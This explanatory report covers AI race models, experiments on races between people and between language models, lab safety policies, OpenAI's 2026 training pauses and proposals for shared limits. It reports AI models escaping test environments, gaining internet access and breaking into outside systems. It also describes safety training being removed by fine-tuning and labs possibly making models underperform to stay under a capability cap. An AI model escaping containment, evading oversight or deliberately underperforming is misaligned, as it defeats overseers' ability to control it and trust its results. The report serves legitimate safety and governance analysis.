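In the main calculation, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent to a lab, with 0.25 percent from getting its money sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning. Since the lab counts only a third of the danger, it accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by three times as much, about 8.3 percent. Labs under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over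 the period.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

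Gan attributes the excess risk to two forces, the contest and the hazard externality, and the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing it second closes 39 percent, and the average is 65 percent. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take more risk for any given prize.

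These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest's importance is partly assumed. No contest strength produces that result if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not for a race at full speed.

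In the model, labs also respond to safety rules by speeding up. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, but with the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 percent. A common rule would also reduce the risk more than one lab slowing down alone. If one of the three labs slowed to the common-rule pace, the other two would cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent.

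On openness, Gan appears to contradict Bostrom. Gan's model predicts that if every lab published all its findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In the 2013 formula, by contrast, a team with no lead has no room for safety, because it can still beat its rival by cutting precautions. In Gan's case, nobody can get ahead, because each discovery immediately moves every lab forward. In practice, labs publish their findings late and only in part, which restores the advantage of private research, and Gan leaves out the foreign rivals that would also read them. Bostrom's argument is therefore the better guide to competition between the United States and China.

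### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other participant's company. In every round, both participants chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their own company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, giving an expected length of nine rounds.

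Unsafe development also paid better in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

The winner then faced a risk of losing everything earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups. A player who lost the race kept their round earnings without this risk.

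A race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60 percent shows why players are tempted to choose Unsafe. If both always choose Safe, each ends with 9 units plus half the prize, 59 in total. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player has a 6.7 percent risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, and can expect about 103 units. If both always choose Unsafe, however, each can expect only about 27.

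Participants chose Unsafe in 64 percent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would affect how often a person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People did respond somewhat to risk, since the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

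The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's most recent choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had done so. The researchers found this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. It also doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, because each choice depended on everything that happened earlier in the race.

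The paper's title claims that falling behind drives unsafe choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment could not measure how much safer people would have been without competition.

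### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models at the same three levels of risk. They compared 60 records of play from each model with the records of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

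Similar averages could come from very different behaviour. People varied widely, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, although the same change barely affected people. Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using two of the models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Most of the theory predicts that danger rises steadily as players are added, but neither model showed this. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the races did not isolate the effect of the number of players.

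The researchers' description of a player affected its choices more than the structure of the race did. They gave some models a persona with one of six attitudes to risk, and models with the boldest persona chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often than those with the most cautious. The models may also not have fully understood the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how language models respond to instructions than about races between companies or countries.

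### From games to states

The models show that a race can reduce safety even if no competitor enjoys risk or misjudges it. They also predict that a wider lead leaves more room for precautions and that greater enmity leaves less. The models can't be used to estimate how large these effects are between the United States and China, because nobody knows how many months of lead correspond to a Δ of 0.2 or how to measure enmity between governments. The section on chip controls examines the separate factual question of whether developers use a lead to improve safety.

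For states, the effect of a race on safety depends heavily on how bad they believe losing would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which competitors deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect this to leave them worse off on average. They reason that only the country that deploys first has at least a small chance of controlling the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who reason this way could tolerate a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI.

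The argument is sound if finishing second means ruin, but if it means only lower exports and less influence, accepting such a risk would be a serious mistake. In the 2013 model, a team with a lead of 0.3 can take complete precautions if its rival's enmity is 0.3. A government that describes the race as a fight for survival may therefore make it more dangerous, whether or not that is accurate.

The experiment differs from competition between states in ways that could change the result in either direction. Its participants were anonymous, could not talk to each other and played for a few pounds. Governments can negotiate, pass laws and send inspectors, and they have far more to lose. The setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas a serious AI disaster could harm both countries. Shared harm gives a government a reason to want its rival to be careful, but it also means that a government's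 own caution only partly protects its people, since the rival's mistakes could still harm them.

Companies, rather than governments, make most decisions about safety, and they have domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. An American lab might cut its testing because of competition from another American lab, even if China were years behind.

### When unsafe products lose

One objection is that careless developers can lose races too. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested to Stuart Armstrong that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a danger but acknowledges that it does not always reduce safety, because legal liability and the advantages of reliable systems can change the outcome.

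The 2013 model can take this into account with one change. Let b be the share of the cost of precautions that a team recovers through a better product. Precautions then slow the team by only (1 − b)s, and the highest safety level the leader can afford becomes

s = Δ / (e × (1 − b))

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.6, the team can reach a safety level of 0.33 and stay ahead if it recovers none of the capability it gives up for precautions, and 0.67 if it recovers half. If it recovers two-thirds or more, it can take complete precautions. The objection is therefore correct for precautions that restore most of the capability given up for them.

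Many precautions against accidents are easier to sell than protection against misuse. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produced output that a person could check in seconds. The market works less well when checking is slow or the harm falls on someone else. For instance, a customer cannot easily tell whether a developer spent three months or three weeks looking for rare dangerous behaviour.

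Commercial punishment takes time because it works through repeated sales. When a product fails, customers leave, and the developer improves it or goes out of business. If the first sufficiently powerful AI decides the race, as the 2013 model assumes, its developer may have won before the failure appears. Reputation has more time to affect sales if leadership keeps changing hands.

Liability can make a developer pay for harm to third parties. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability would discourage unsafe deployment even when the possible harm is existential, because it raises the expected cost before the developer acts. This depends on a court that can enforce payment. An American court can do so against an American company, but neither the US nor the Chinese government would let the other's courts decide how much risk its national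 AI programme may take.

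## How AI developers act when rivals are close behind

In the race models, a developer with a close rival takes fewer precautions than it would alone. The conduct of the leading American labs in 2025 and 2026 only partly supports this. Their safety policies allow weaker safeguards when competitors are careless, but OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

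### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. All three have published versions that make their promises depend on what others do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

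The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 90 percent of requests for attack code, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters block 40 percent. Criminals can switch to the rival, so OpenAI's stricter filters prevent less harm than before and still obstruct legitimate customers. The clause could then allow OpenAI to relax its filters, as long as they still block more than 40 percent. The drawback is that the least careful developer sets the minimum for every company that follows the rule, so one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

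Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. The October 2024 version kept that approach but added that Anthropic might loosen its own requirements if another developer was passing the same danger threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the steps it will take regardless of what other developers do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Its promise to delay development now applies mainly when Anthropic has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is serious.

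That condition closely resembles the 2013 race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. It offers the least protection when several labs are equally advanced, which is when the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic's defence is that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. These clauses suggest that the companies expect competitive pressure and want room to respond to it, but they don't show that any company has lowered its safeguards.

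### OpenAI's two pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on an upcoming model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework.

A broader pause followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed it to the break-in at Hugging Face by models that had escaped from a test, and to the early evidence about Astra. The pause covered only part of the company's training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Axios reported a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward signal when it succeeds. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*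 (2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments, do more alignment research and expand its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

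The second pause began on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to an internal research model that escaped a restricted training environment that day and gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training has run without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

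During the second pause, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for itself and other developers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

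Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, whereas the race models concern precautions that developers take beforehand. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, OpenAI's record fits the race models better than the pauses alone suggest. Competition may have weakened its precautions until a public failure made the danger, and the possible legal and commercial costs, hard to ignore. Even so, OpenAI could have tried to repair its safeguards while training continued, but it chose the more expensive option of pausing.

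### What the pauses cost

There is little public evidence for OpenAI's claim that pausing hurt its competitive position. On 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, the company presented many new products at its developer conference. Basu recounts that it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The pauses had stopped research on future models but not sales of existing ones.

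OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The release date and ranking don't show whether Anthropic gained from the pauses, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell when Astra would have been released without them or how good it would have been.

Gan's model of the commercial race gives a rough idea of how much more a lab loses the longer it pauses. Three labs that are level each have a 33 percent chance of winning the commercial prize. If one falls behind by 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, its chance drops to 32 percent. A six-month delay would lower it to 24 percent, and a one-year delay to 17 percent. If all three paused together for six months, each would keep its 33 percent chance and lose only about 1.5 percent of the value of its business because of the delay.

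The figure for 25 days probably overstates OpenAI's loss, since the August pause covered only some training. The figures for longer pauses could be too low. In the formula, the loss grows smoothly, but a real pause of a few weeks can fit between two product launches without customers noticing. A six-month pause could set a developer back a whole generation of models, and the developer would also have to keep paying for idle chips or find other uses for them. OpenAI's experience is therefore good evidence that a leading lab can stop for weeks and remain near the front, but it doesn't tell us much about pauses of months.

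### Calls for a shared limit

People inside AI companies have asked for common rules because a company that stops alone risks being overtaken by its rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technical means of slowing frontier development. Such tools matter because developers have little reason to honour a limit that nobody can check.

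In September Amodei made his own call for slower development, and his rivals Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon publicly supported it. This is consistent with the race models, in which competitors can prefer mutual restraint but still be unwilling to slow down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh examine when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and the danger does not shrink as that gap widens. Both firms race if the danger is low, and racing stops being a stable outcome if it is high. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. A credible shared standard would be most useful in this middle range because it could change those expectations. Faster progress in safety research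 also favours restraint, since a firm that pauses has a shorter wait.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such a standard. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The limits would rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards and as human abilities grew. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass.

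### Perplexity as a yardstick

To judge when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability, p, that the model assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) For a passage of n words,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

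Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave each word a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, so a lower score is better.

Developers can calculate the measure on any text. It tends to fall steadily as they train larger models on more data, so they could roughly predict when a new model would reach a limit. Many ordinary tests, by contrast, stop being informative once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. OpenAI published its own scores over time to help establish a common measure.

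Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is that a lab close to the limit could keep improving its models without crossing it, by moving computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Pre-training teaches a network to predict text, which directly lowers its perplexity. Reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks, such as repairing a program, and can make it much more capable without improving its predictions. OpenAI partly halted this kind of training in August and now wants safety documentation for it. A limit based on perplexity alone could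 encourage labs to do more of it.

Developers normally want their models to score well on tests, but a cap would give them a reason to cheat by making a model score poorly. A lab could, for instance, submit a version trained to predict text slightly worse. An inspector might detect this with access to the weights and training records, but not from the published score alone. Kaplan's criticism is weaker against OpenAI's actual proposal, which was to combine perplexity with other tests, but the labs have not yet agreed on which tests to use.

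### The White House Accord

The companies have already signed one joint commitment, though it does not limit how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the corporate signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

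The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
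- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says that laws may eventually make sense, but it creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

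Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results and lets each lab develop as fast as it likes. Labs would then respond to better safety work by speeding up, which would cancel part of its benefit, as happens with mandatory safety spending in his model. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent, but it would fall to 63 percent if labs did not speed up. If only one of the three labs kept a voluntary pledge to slow down, the pledge would achieve about a quarter as much as a binding rule.

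The model omits what may be the accord's main benefit, which is that an outside auditor and an independent board committee could act on a warning that executives had ignored. The New York Times alleged that executives at OpenAI ignored such a warning. How much the auditor and committee achieve will depend on whether companies give them real access and independence, since the accord provides no way to force a signatory to do so.

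### Competition law

An agreement to slow down carries a legal risk that a safety audit largely avoids. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers with less choice or worse products, and a joint decision to delay better models could do that. In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action alleging that the developers had illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying customers, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. They will have to prove that the developers made an agreement, and the developers' public support for the same idea is not enough by itself. A company that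 pauses on its own, as OpenAI did, makes no such agreement.

US courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety does not automatically count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could refuse to compete on price because cheap work might endanger the public.

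Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that they want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

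The suspicion that AI agreements protect leading companies from competition is reasonable, but it applies better to some agreements than to others. A cap on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to keep rivals out. Leading companies could still profit from it if they spent less on research while charging the same prices. Expensive safety requirements for every developer would be more likely to keep newcomers out.

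In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. One contributor warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance already applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards work. Competition law is therefore a modest obstacle to shared tests and security practices, but it is a serious obstacle to a joint halt in training. If Congress set the limit by law, companies would not need an agreement with one another.

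### Why an American agreement leaves Chinese developers out

All six companies in the White House Accord are American, and neither an antitrust exemption nor an act of Congress would bind Moonshot or DeepSeek in China. A limit that only American developers observed would let Chinese ones catch up. Fudenberg and Koh describe a form of restraint in which the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing, until either safety research or the follower catches up. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

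On that logic, an American halt could last about as long as the American lead. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a halt of 25 days would use up about a fifth of a four-month lead, and a halt of six months could use up all of it. The lead might last longer if Chinese labs depend on new American models to improve their own.

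American companies can therefore adopt audits, sealed training environments and short pauses among themselves without weakening their competitive position much. A halt of many months would be hard to sustain unless Chinese developers joined it and each side could verify that the other was complying. That would require an agreement between governments, which is why the employees' statement asked for an international effort.

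## What releasing a model's weights does to its safeguards

OpenAI could pause, repair and restart its most capable models in 2026 because they ran only on machines it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop work on the next version, but copies of the released one keep running on other people's computers, with whatever faults they had at release.

### What the developer loses

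The developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters what users send and receive, looks for signs of abuse across many requests, and closes the accounts of abusers. Only the effect of the training is stored in the weights. The other safeguards are separate software on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

Flaws in safeguards are also harder to fix once a model's weights are released. If researchers find a way past the safeguards of a hosted model, its developer can change the filters for every user the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

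Safety training stays in the weights after release, but a little further training can be enough to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that this can take only minutes. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe a study in which people did so while fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

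Gomes points out that closed models have the same weakness if their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. However, those developers can inspect the customer's training data and delete the fine-tuned model.

### Hardware, money and skill

Publishing a very large model's weights does not give everyone the means to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need ten of these chips just to load the model.

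Few people own such machines, but many can rent them or pay a company that runs the model. An analyst told Scientific American that large hosting platforms such as Databricks would probably offer K3 once its weights were out. Commercial hosts can watch for abuse and turn customers away, so some oversight remains, but it depends on many companies with different rules. Smaller models don't need a host. Gomes notes that free programs run compressed models on ordinary computers, and that the price of answers as good as GPT-3.5's fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware is therefore a barrier mainly for the newest and largest models, and only for a time.

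Skill is a more lasting limit. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the full 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. But K3 started with access to the network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attacker would have to break in first and avoid detection.

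Money is a smaller obstacle. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. That many tokens would cost at most about $350 at the prices CAISI (2026) lists for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Filtering the training data

Training a model to refuse mostly teaches it to withhold what it knows. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model might be a more lasting safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Their software searched every training document for terms linked to dangerous research, and about 92 percent of documents passed. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the documents that failed. In the milder version, a small AI classifier checked some of those documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

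The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. They asked the models questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

To imitate an attacker, the researchers next trained the models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, each an adjustment to the weights. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

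A determined group could retrain a model for far more than 10,000 steps, which took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to find than computing power, since the questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtered models can also use dangerous information that a user supplies or a search tool finds, although a person who can already find the right text needs less help from a model. None of the defences in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

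Filtering training data also works better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing behaviors such as rudeness or a willingness to help criminals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up these behaviors almost anywhere. Hacking is hard to filter out because it draws heavily on ordinary programming skill.

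Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, fits this pattern. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training but kept general coding. K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for an unfiltered version. But Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, so the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

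One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. Filtering the data used in that further training could not remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how quickly a user could train the missing skill back in.

### Training that resists later changes

Some researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguard harder to train away. In circuit breaking, they train the model so that dangerous subjects, but not ordinary ones, scramble its internal calculations. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker's retraining while building the safeguard and adjust the model until the safeguard survives it.

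In the biology tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering until the model was retrained, then failed quickly, even when the retraining used only ordinary Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, the leading version of tamper-resistant training. TAR needs a lot of computing power, and earlier studies had found that it struggled to resist retraining and made models less fluent.

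Circuit breaking fills one gap in filtering by making a model worse at using dangerous text that a user supplies. Models with both safeguards resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one.

### Removable modules

Filtering gives a model one fixed set of abilities, so a vetted virology laboratory gets the same weakened model as everyone else. Anthropic notes that training a second frontier model for such customers would be prohibitively expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to get several models from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the company AE Studio with Anthropic.

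The GRAM method adds a small module of extra units to the network for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the software adjusts the virology module more often than the rest of the network, so the knowledge collects there. The developer can later delete the module. In principle, the developer could publish the weights without the dangerous modules and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers.

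The main test of GRAM used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as filtering, which keeps the subject out of the training data. Both methods held up strongly against malicious retraining, while an older method, which tries to make a finished model forget, lost most of its effect. The four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM also isolated the dangerous subjects better than filtering when half the training data had no labels.

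The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion weights and found that deletion worked better in larger models, but only by a relative measure. They compared each model with an ordinary one of the same size and measured how far through training the ordinary model was when it performed equally well.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their bigger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. Suppose deletion sets a small model back to 20 percent of its training, and a model trained with 20 times as much computing power back to 5 percent. The larger model has lost a greater share, but it keeps the equivalent of five times as much training (0.05 × 20 = 1, compared with 0.2). This matters at the frontier because K3 is more than 500 times the size of the largest model Roland and colleagues tried. They have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions,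 and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

### Tests of open-weight models

No method guarantees that safeguards will last, so a cautious developer has to assume that users will remove them. OpenAI made this assumption with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company acted as a skilled attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking.

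Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss may have added slightly to the biological abilities already available from other open-weight models. But these results apply to the training methods and tools of 2025, and people can later use better ones with the same weights.

Government institutes have tested several Chinese models. One test in the joint assessment of K3 used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the best cyber skills in June, scored 24 percent. But K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

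K3's safeguards blocked none of this work, but the assessment does not reveal whether American safeguards would have done better, because the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full abilities. In an earlier test, a DeepSeek model also refused none of CAISI's requests for help with various hacks and internet frauds, according to Just Security. A skilled attacker could remove stronger refusals, but they would still hinder people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

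By December 2026 the best open-weight model was much more capable. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

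### Marginal risk

OpenAI's rule for relaxing its safeguards depends on marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to existing dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step way to assess it:

1. Identify the threat.
2. Establish how large the risk is without the open model.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
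4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

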